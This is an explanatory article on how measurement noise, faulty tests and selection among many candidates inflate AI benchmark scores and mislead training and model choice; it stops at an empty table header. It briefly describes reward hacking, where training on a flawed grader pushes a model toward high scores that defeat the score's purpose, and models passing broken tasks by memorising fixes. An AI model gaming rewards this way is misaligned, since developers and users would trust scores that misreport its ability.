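# How measurement noise in evaluation scores affects the training and selection of AI systems

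## What is measurement noise in an AI system's score, and where does it come from?

Developers measure an AI system by giving it tasks and recording how well it does. The tasks may be mathematics problems with known answers, bugs to fix in a computer program, or open questions that call for judgement. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the result, usually a percentage, is the system's score. The grader, which assigns the score, may be a set of software tests, an answer checker, a person or another AI model. Scores contain error because the number of tasks is limited, the same system answers differently on different attempts, and graders make mistakes. Measurement noise is the random part of that error, which would average out to zero over enough repeated measurements.

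One use of scores is to train AI systems. Most current systems are built on language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These adjustments add up over many thousands of repetitions, and no person reads most of the attempts. If the grader accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces whatever produced it, and the model may drift into reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

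People also use scores to choose between systems. A developer who has trained twenty versions of a model keeps the one with the best score, a customer picks a product from a public ranking, and a company checks scores before it releases a model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that such results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so it overstates how good that system is (the winner's curse).

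### True score, observed score and two kinds of error

The simplest model of a score is

observed score = true score + error.

The true score is the average result a system would get over unlimited tasks and runs of the same kind, with error-free grading. Evaluators have to estimate it because they can't run unlimited tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) models the score on a single question as the system's average on that question over many attempts, plus a random part with a mean of zero. It also treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

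Systematic error differs from noise because it recurs for the same kind of answer or system and does not average out. If a system scores well because it happened to draw easy tasks, that is noise, and the next draw is as likely to lower its score. If a test rejects every correct program that has an unexpected function name, that is systematic error, because the test repeats the mistake on every run. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the noise but not the systematic error, so the estimate becomes more precise but is still centered on the wrong value.

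A pass-or-fail grader can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Suppose a system answers 70% of tasks correctly, and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The system's score would then average 64.5%, with 63 points from correct answers and 1.5 from wrong ones. Adding more tasks would reduce the random variation around 64.5% but would not bring the average closer to 70%. Under the same grader, a system that answers 72% of tasks correctly would average 66.2%, so a real gap of 2 points would shrink to 1.7.

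Noise matters more when the systems being compared have similar true scores. The reliability ratio is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely numbers scatter around their average.) If a group of systems has true scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the benchmark's random error has a standard deviation of 2, the variances are 9 and 4, and the ratio is 9/13, or about 0.69. If a developer uses the same benchmark to compare several versions of one model, whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the ratio drops to 1/5, meaning four-fifths of the variance in observed scores is noise.

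### The sample of tasks

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of the scores an evaluator would get by repeatedly drawing new sets of tasks. For a true score *p* on *n* pass-or-fail tasks, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the true score is 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.21/500), or about 2 points, so the observed score would fall between 66% and 74% in roughly 95% of samples. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

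Comparing two systems is harder, since both scores contain error. If each system is tested on its own set of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.21/*n*). Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons between equally good systems. A 2-point gap reaches that threshold only with about 4,000 tasks per system. With 500 tasks per system, the same gap is 0.7 standard errors, which is very weak evidence of a real difference.

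Giving both systems the same tasks greatly reduces the number needed, because a task that both pass or both fail adds nothing to the gap between them. Suppose the systems disagree on 10% of tasks, with the better one alone passing 6% and the other alone passing 4%. The standard error of the difference is then √((0.10 − 0.02²)/*n*), and about 960 tasks are enough for an observed gap of 2 points to reach the threshold. But with 960 tasks, a true gap of 2 points would clear the threshold only about half the time, because the observed gap falls below the true one as often as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes roughly twice as many tasks.

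Disagreement on 10% of tasks is also fairly low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. It found a rule of thumb for two models of similar strength that answer each question once, which is that the variance of the paired difference is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their score. At a score of 70%, this means the models disagree on about 21% of tasks, and distinguishing the 2-point gap from noise then takes about 2,000 tasks.

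All of these figures are correct only if tasks are independent, and often they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 groups of related material. For Anthropic models, Miller computed a standard error on DROP of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the grouping. On MGSM, which has the same school mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

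### Variation from run to run

An AI system's score changes when it is asked the same questions again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects. For each task, the system writes a code change and hidden tests check whether it works. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the evaluator picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that is meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words. The total standard error on 500 pass-or-fail tasks cannot exceed 2.24 points, so run-to-run variation made up at least 45% of the variance.

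Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on office work in business software, Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Doubao scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain its low score.

Evaluators can reduce run-to-run noise by averaging several attempts at each task. In an example from Miller, the model's chances of solving each task are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two attempts per task cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the noise from the choice of tasks remains. In Wang's paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from run-to-run noise was usually more than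 twice that from the choice of questions, and in a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified it was about six times as large. Averaging over five consecutive saved copies of each model in that comparison raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5 without adding tasks.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce run-to-run noise. It changes the system under test, and it can turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and one it gets right 40% of the time into one it always gets wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that averaging repeated answers cannot remove. Wang also objects to error bars that cover only run-to-run variation, as those of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench did, because they are too narrow for claims about tasks outside the set.

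### Prompts and hardware settings

A coding agent is a model that works through many steps on a machine, using tools such as a command line. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the machine's configuration can move scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's experiments, reports a difference of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources, out of six tested. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mainly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, it let agents solve problems they could not solve before, which in effect made the test easier. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated time, processor and memory limits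 for version 4.0 and report fewer timeouts and errors.

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what changes when the evaluator repeats the measurement. Across many laboratories with different machines, for example, differences in hardware raise some scores and lower others. If one laboratory always uses the same machine, the hardware shifts all its scores up or down by a constant amount, which more runs on that machine will not reveal.

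The wording of the prompt also affects the score, as does the choice of grader when another model does the grading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that the usual error bars ignore both. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the data grew, because the interval narrowed around a figure that one particular prompt and grader had already shifted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's result as standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small in typical evaluations, which would make the correct error bar 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the printed one. Messing's remedy is to spread the budget over several prompts and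 graders. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, this roughly halved the estimation error at the same cost.

### Disagreement between graders

Where no answer key exists, evaluators often ask a model to say which of two answers is better. These graders have consistent biases. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimated them on MT-Bench, an older set of conversations, with GPT-4 as the grader. In an otherwise even contest, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The paper also estimates a larger advantage for models from the grader's own family, but that estimate is less trustworthy because it has no confidence interval and the paper's correction raised those models' ratings, when removing favouritism should lower them. Rankings with and without the full correction ordered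 about one pair of models in ten differently, and more comparisons under the same grader would not have removed that difference.

Human experts disagree as well. When OpenAI had both software engineers and AI agents look for faulty tasks in a coding benchmark, the engineers identified 249 and the agent-based review identified 200. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements about the kind of fault overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged.

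### Faulty tasks and tests

Those reviews were part of a series of 2026 audits that found more error than most users of the benchmarks had allowed for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. For instance, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave the function any other name crashed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the task description, and the remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

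OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It implies that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were unfair, and that a system relying on skill alone could solve roughly 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find false positives, because a test that accepts wrong answers produces passes.

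The false negatives also affected some systems more than others. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory, evidently from training data, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. A model trained on the original fix can supply the function name that the test requires. The flawed tests therefore favoured exposure to the benchmark over programming skill, and this kind of error can change how systems rank.

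OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice later in 2026. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and closer review by agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that passes 80.3% of tasks gets at least 10 percentage points of its score from broken ones. Models may pass some broken tasks from memory or by guessing an unstated requirement. They may pass others because the tests don't catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

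Mathematics benchmarks also have errors in their answer keys. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, with Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listing 135 corrected problems and 12 deletions, or 42% of the original 350, which left 338. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all the models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed similar. The faulty problems had therefore made the models look worse at mathematics than they were, but had much less effect on which model looked best.

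### Which ways of reducing noise worked

Since true scores can't be observed, it is hard to show that a cleaner measurement leads to better choices. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a choice developers often face. They try out training data on small, cheap models, then train a large model on the data that did best. The test uses models trained on 25 different collections of text, at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. It compares two collections at a time and measures how often the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. This share is called decision accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%. The full study, presented at the NeurIPS conference, covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models, including models beyond those in this test.

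The study computed two quantities for each benchmark. Signal is the difference between the best and the worst model's score, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by that model's average. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training, and the scatter across checkpoints closely tracked the scatter from retraining a model with new random starting values or a new order of data. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither quantity alone was a good predictor. Like the reliability ratio, it compares the spread between systems with random scatter, but it omits the variation due to which tasks are in the benchmark, because every checkpoint is tested on the same ones.

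Heineman and colleagues then tried three remedies. One was to drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 MMLU subtasks with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full set, and using only 6 subtasks of AutoBencher, a machine-written benchmark, raised it by 5 points. A smaller test can therefore be better than a larger one if the parts removed are mostly noise. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of a badly made task, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subtasks with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But this evidence is weak, since MMLU has 57 subtasks and chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

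Averaging each model's score over its last checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. The changes on individual benchmarks were mostly under one percentage point, and decision accuracy fell slightly on five of the benchmarks in the paper's main results when the researchers averaged scores for both the small and the large models.

The largest gains came from replacing pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous measure. Bits per byte measures how much probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, so a model that comes closer to the answer scores better even if it still fails. The table gives results for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models.

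| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Same, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Same, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
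| Average of all 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. Much of the gain came on tasks that such small models almost never solve, where pass rates are too close to zero to compare, so it may not carry over to large models that pass often. Another drawback is that the measure rates the probability of a reference text rather than the ability to produce a correct answer. When the researchers used small models to forecast the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, switching to this measure reduced the error on 73% of benchmarks, but on the question-answering set SQuAD the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

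## By how much does the top score overstate the system that earned it?

The winner's curse arises even if every score is unbiased before ranking, because a system is more likely to come first when measurement error happens to raise its score. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in 1971 in auctions of oil leases, where the highest bidder tends to be the company that most overestimated the oil.

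### The best of ten equal systems

Suppose ten systems all have a true score of 70%, and each answers its own set of 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 2.05 points. The errors approximately follow a normal distribution, and the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected top score is therefore 70 + 1.54 × 2.05, or about 73.2%, although the system that earned it would average 70% on new tasks.

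The inflation grows slowly with the number of systems. The largest draw averages 0.56 for two systems, 2.25 for fifty and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten systems to a hundred raises the inflation from 3.2 points to 5.1.

Most benchmarks give every system the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. If the tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, so this shared error doesn't affect which system comes first. Let ρ be the correlation between two systems' errors. The shared error then makes up a fraction ρ of the error variance, and each system's own error the remaining 1 − ρ. Because the shared error also averages out to zero, only the systems' own errors inflate the top score, by 1.54 × 2.05 × √(1 − ρ) on average. At a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls from 3.2 points to 2.2.

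Inflation also depends on how close the competitors' true scores are. For two systems it equals *s* × φ(Δ/*s*), where Δ is the gap between their true scores, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between their errors, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For a given *s*, inflation is greatest when the true scores are equal and falls quickly as the gap grows. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 500 tasks and independent errors. When the true scores are 50.0% and 50.5%, the winning score is about 1.2 points too high on average. When they are 50% and 60%, the inflation is less than 0.01 points, because the better system wins almost every time, whether noise raises or lowers its score.

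### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler gave the decision-theory version of the problem its name in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. Their remedy is to pull every estimate towards a prior expectation before choosing. For a group of test scores this gives

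estimated true score = group mean + reliability ratio × (observed score − group mean).

The formula is exact if true scores and errors both follow bell curves. Among systems that score 76% in a group averaging 70%, more are good systems that had good luck than excellent systems that had bad luck, because excellent systems are rarer. With a reliability ratio of 0.69, the best estimate of a 76% scorer's true score is 74.1%. With a ratio of 0.2, it is only 71.2%. The formula is right on average at every observed score, including the highest, so the evaluator doesn't need a further correction for the number of entrants.

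The same reasoning gives the expected inflation when the systems' true scores differ. If the errors have standard deviation σ and the true scores have standard deviation τ, the expected inflation is the average largest draw multiplied by σ²/√(τ² + σ²). The table shows the inflation for independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Number of systems | Inflation if all are equally good | If true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point | If 3 points |
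|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

On a real leaderboard, it is hard to choose which group's average to shrink scores towards. Xu and colleagues tried a version of shrinkage on simulated leaderboards of 173 models, where they knew the true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced this only to 1.10. A likely reason is that the 173 models ranged from very weak to very strong, which made the reliability ratio for the whole group close to 1. The winner was really competing with only the few models near the top, whose true scores were much closer together. Shrinking towards the average of those models would have removed more of the inflation, but the evaluator would have to decide which models to include.

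### Estimating the inflation on public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues avoid that decision by using a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new data by resampling the existing data. It starts from a grid of results with one row for each task and one column for each model, and runs as follows.

1. Draw *m* rows at random, allowing repeats, where *m* is smaller than the number of tasks *N*. The study uses *N* to the power 0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Keeping each row whole preserves the effect of shared tasks.
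2. Score and rank all the models on the drawn rows alone.
3. Take the model that came first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn rows. The difference is the luck that helped it win this draw.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the published top score.

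The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Near the bottom of a group of equal models, the correction usually raises the score, since those models tended to be unlucky.

Drawing fewer than *N* rows matters because small gaps on the published leaderboard are partly noise. A standard bootstrap, which draws all *N* rows, gives those gaps too much weight and makes the top models look further apart than they are. In the simulation with 173 models, the top score was still inflated by 0.46 points after correction with the standard bootstrap, compared with 0.21 points with the smaller draws.

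Across 14 benchmarks from five families, the correction to the top score ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeds one point on seven of them. The resamples also show how often each model lands at each rank. Xu and colleagues take the central 80% of each model's ranks as its range, and put neighbouring models in one tier as long as all their ranges share a rank. The top tier has more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The table shows a selection.

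| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction (points) | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 | 1 |
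| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 0.09 | 2 |

The SWE-bench Verified figures come from the benchmark's official leaderboard of February 27, 2026. Two coding agents, both built on Claude 4.5 Opus, were tied for first at 79.2%. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. Because of the tie, we average it with the correction for second place, which gives 0.90. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place model in 26.4%. If thirteen equally good models had independent errors, the top score would be inflated by about 3 points at this level, so shared tasks and real differences between the models must have removed much of that inflation.

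The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, which is very weak evidence of progress. Seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation estimated for the 2026 leaders. Those seven may still reflect real improvements, because each previous record was inflated too, which cancels some of the error in the comparison, and the inflation may have been different at each date.

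### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark in half 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, where the winner had no advantage from selection. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.73. Halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times that of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. The correction worked less well on the two benchmarks with 50 tasks, leaving 3.2 of the original 7.8 points on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks and removing 1.6 points too many on the airline tasks.

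Even a correction that is right on average leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one winner. In the simulations, the typical error in the winner's score (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction can't account for how lucky a particular winner was.

The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between groups. When one model is well ahead, the correction is too large. In the two-system example with a 10-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points when the real inflation was below 0.01. The method also treats tasks as independent draws from a larger population, but scores on tasks from the same source may rise and fall together. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks in a project vary together, the correction for first place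 barely changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 models to four. On the telecom benchmark, the same check raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though that figure is rough because there were only three groups of tasks.

Smaller resamples gave a larger correction on every benchmark, up to 1.91 points for first place on SWE-bench Verified, so the published figures are at the low end of the range that Xu and colleagues tried. None of these corrections addresses systematic error from sources such as the faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

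Evaluators can also reduce the inflation by adding tasks, but halving it takes four times as many tasks, as with the standard error. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to cut the expected inflation to half a point, and about 63,000 to cut it to a tenth of a point.

Rescoring the winner on a held-out set is simpler than any of this, if the evaluator has tasks to spare. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) points out that splitting the data removes the winner's curse when there is a limited list of options and each option's score is an unbiased average. Splitting may fail when a predictive model supplies the scores, because models trained on separate data can still share a systematic error. The paper simulates assigning refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could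 beat a random one, and the usual evaluation method still estimated employment gains of about 60%.

### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can bring the winner's curse into a leaderboard by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena allowed this. They combined data on 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. They asked the site to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the site.

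Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which one system's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means winning 51.6%.

The argument about size concerns a simulation in the paper that critics read as showing a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note, puts the effect at "an order of magnitude less than claimed". The note is unsigned, but it almost certainly comes from the team behind Chatbot Arena, because it describes its simulation as the team's own work and Arena, the organisation that runs the site, makes the same argument in its official reply. Arena estimates the gain there at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

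The note mainly objects that the simulation takes the highest of several draws from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this width determines the answer. The right width depends on the number of votes, and the note says each model gets at least 3,000. It adds that the site keeps collecting votes from new users after a variant is chosen, which dilutes the early luck. It also objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, when finding the better variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

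A rough calculation supports the smaller number. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of the rating is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The best of 50 identical variants would then be about 14 points too high, close to Arena's 11. The best of 20 identical variants would gain 100 points only if each rating had a standard error of about 54 points, which corresponds to about 40 votes. Nearly all of a 100-point gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants.

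Luck inflates the top score more when votes are few. In Arena's reply, two submissions of the same model scored 1069 and 1054, with a margin of ±27 points on the higher score. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical variants measured this precisely would score about 27 points too high. Later votes would reduce the inflation, but if the site pools them with the earlier ones, a variant picked after 3,000 votes would still have half its initial inflation after 3,000 more.

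Singh and colleagues have a stronger case when they question what real differences between variants' Chatbot Arena ratings mean. A variant's true rating is the average preference of the site's voters, so a developer who tests 27 variants may be finding the one that best suits those voters. More votes would not correct for that. In one of the paper's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a model, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

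Arena also disputes that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It says it published its testing policy in March 2024, lets any provider test as many variants as capacity allows, and helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025. In its first public response, Arena said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena had not addressed the main point, because companies can still choose which model to release by its score and leave the other scores unpublished. As a partial remedy, Arena then promised that if a provider has tested more than 10 models in parallel, it will mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. In the abstract of its NeurIPS version, *The Leaderboard Illusion* still claims that choosing the best score biases the ratings, but no longer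 names Meta as the company with 27 variants.

### How far the top ranks move

Rankings near the top can be fragile even when the scores are based on many votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model came first. Those three votes were chosen for their influence, however, and reversing votes at random barely changed the overall ranking. The result shows how close the top two models were, but not how often chance alone would swap them.

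Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for a more stable ranking by modelling the sources of variation in the scores. They used results for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face that averages scores on six benchmarks. Their statistical model separates a general ability, which raises scores on all six, from abilities specific to one benchmark, and accounts for model size, the kind of tuning, and who submitted the model. They then re-ranked the models by general ability alone.

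The two rankings agreed fairly well overall. Their rank correlation was 0.86, and about 83% of model pairs kept their order. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

Random error is unlikely to explain this. If the two rankings differed only because of noise, and scores followed bell curves, about half of the top 1% would have stayed in place at this correlation. The new ranking also measures something different from the old one, since it leaves out skills that only one benchmark tests. For example, Hardy and colleagues found that gains specific to the instruction-following benchmark came almost entirely from tuning choices. A model tuned heavily for that benchmark could have the highest published average but rank much lower on general ability, even if both scores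 were free of noise.

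## What happens when a system is improved by keeping every change that scores better?

Automated improvement applies selection repeatedly, often on the same small set of tasks, whereas choosing the top entry on a leaderboard applies it once. A typical loop has five steps.

1. Start from a current version of the system, for example a model with a particular prompt, tool or control program.
2. Ask a language model to propose changes, usually after showing it some tasks that the current version failed.
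3. Score each changed version on a selection set.
4. Keep the best one if it scores higher than the current version. Otherwise keep the current version.
5. Go back to step 2.

GEPA works this way on prompts, the Darwin Gödel Machine on the code of a coding agent, and AlphaEvolve on computer programs. Some keep a pool of earlier versions, but all use scores on a limited number of tasks to decide which changes to keep. The rule in step 4 is called greedy acceptance.

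Keeping every change that scores better produces apparent progress even if no change helps. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) considers the case where all versions have the same true score and independent errors. Counting the original as the first, the *i*-th version tested has the highest score so far with probability 1/*i*, so *N* proposals lead to an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1) accepted changes. That is 2.9 changes for 25 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000. After 99 proposals, the version kept scores an average of 2.51 standard errors higher than the original. With 100 tasks and a true score of 70%, this is an apparent gain of 11.5 percentage points. The apparent gain would be smaller in practice, because versions tested on the same tasks share part of their error.

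### A model of one round

Real proposals are not all equally good, and many do harm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a round in which a language model writes several candidates to replace the current version:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

A candidate's measured gain is its score on the selection set minus the current version's score. The shared error is the same for every candidate in the round because the loop compares them all with the same current version on the same tasks. True gains follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and each candidate's own error follows one with standard deviation *e*. If the tasks are new, the measured gain of the best-scoring of four candidates exceeds its true gain by an average of 1.03 × *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²). The same formula applies to leaderboards whose entrants differ in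 true score.

Suppose *s* is 7 points and *e* is also 7 points, which is realistic for a selection set of 16 tasks. The best of four candidates then looks about 5 points better than it is. With 256 tasks, *e* falls to 1.75 points and the overstatement falls to 0.4 points.

Keeping only changes with positive measured gains adds to the overstatement when most proposals are harmful. A change that lowers accuracy by 7 points, measured with a standard error of 7 points, passes only if noise adds more than 7 points to its score, which happens 16% of the time. When it does pass, its measured gain averages 3.7 points.

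In this model, if the average proposal has a true gain of μ and the errors are independent, the best rule for a single round is to accept a change only when its measured gain exceeds −μ*e*²/*s*². Greedy acceptance sets this threshold at zero, which is right only if the average true gain is zero. If the average proposal lowers the true score by 7 points and *s* and *e* are both 7, the threshold should be 7 points.

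### How often changes help

Hu and Tang measured the true gains by scoring every candidate on 600 held-out tasks. In most of their loops, a Qwen model rewrote its own instruction, starting from one sentence such as "Classify the question." They used three benchmarks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (solving school mathematics problems).

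The first rewrite often helped. On TREC, 75 to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the original sentence. In later rounds, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and benchmark, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the instructions made little difference to these figures. Some of the apparent improvements may be noise, because each held-out gain has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

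The model's predictions were good on average but poor in individual cases. In ordinary loops with 16 selection tasks, the gains of first-round changes that passed greedy acceptance were overstated by an average of 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0. But for the smaller Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters), the average overstatement was 1.9 points on TREC, compared with a predicted 5.9, and 12.9 points on Banking77, compared with a predicted 7.0. Each of those Qwen averages covers only four to six accepted changes.

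### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses and design of their main study before the first run. They tested four combinations of model and benchmark, with eight runs of 20 rounds for each acceptance rule and size of selection set. The failed tasks shown to the model came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the measurement without giving the model more examples to learn from. The table shows the results of greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

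| Model and benchmark | Real gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks | Final selection score minus held-out score, 16 tasks | Same, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
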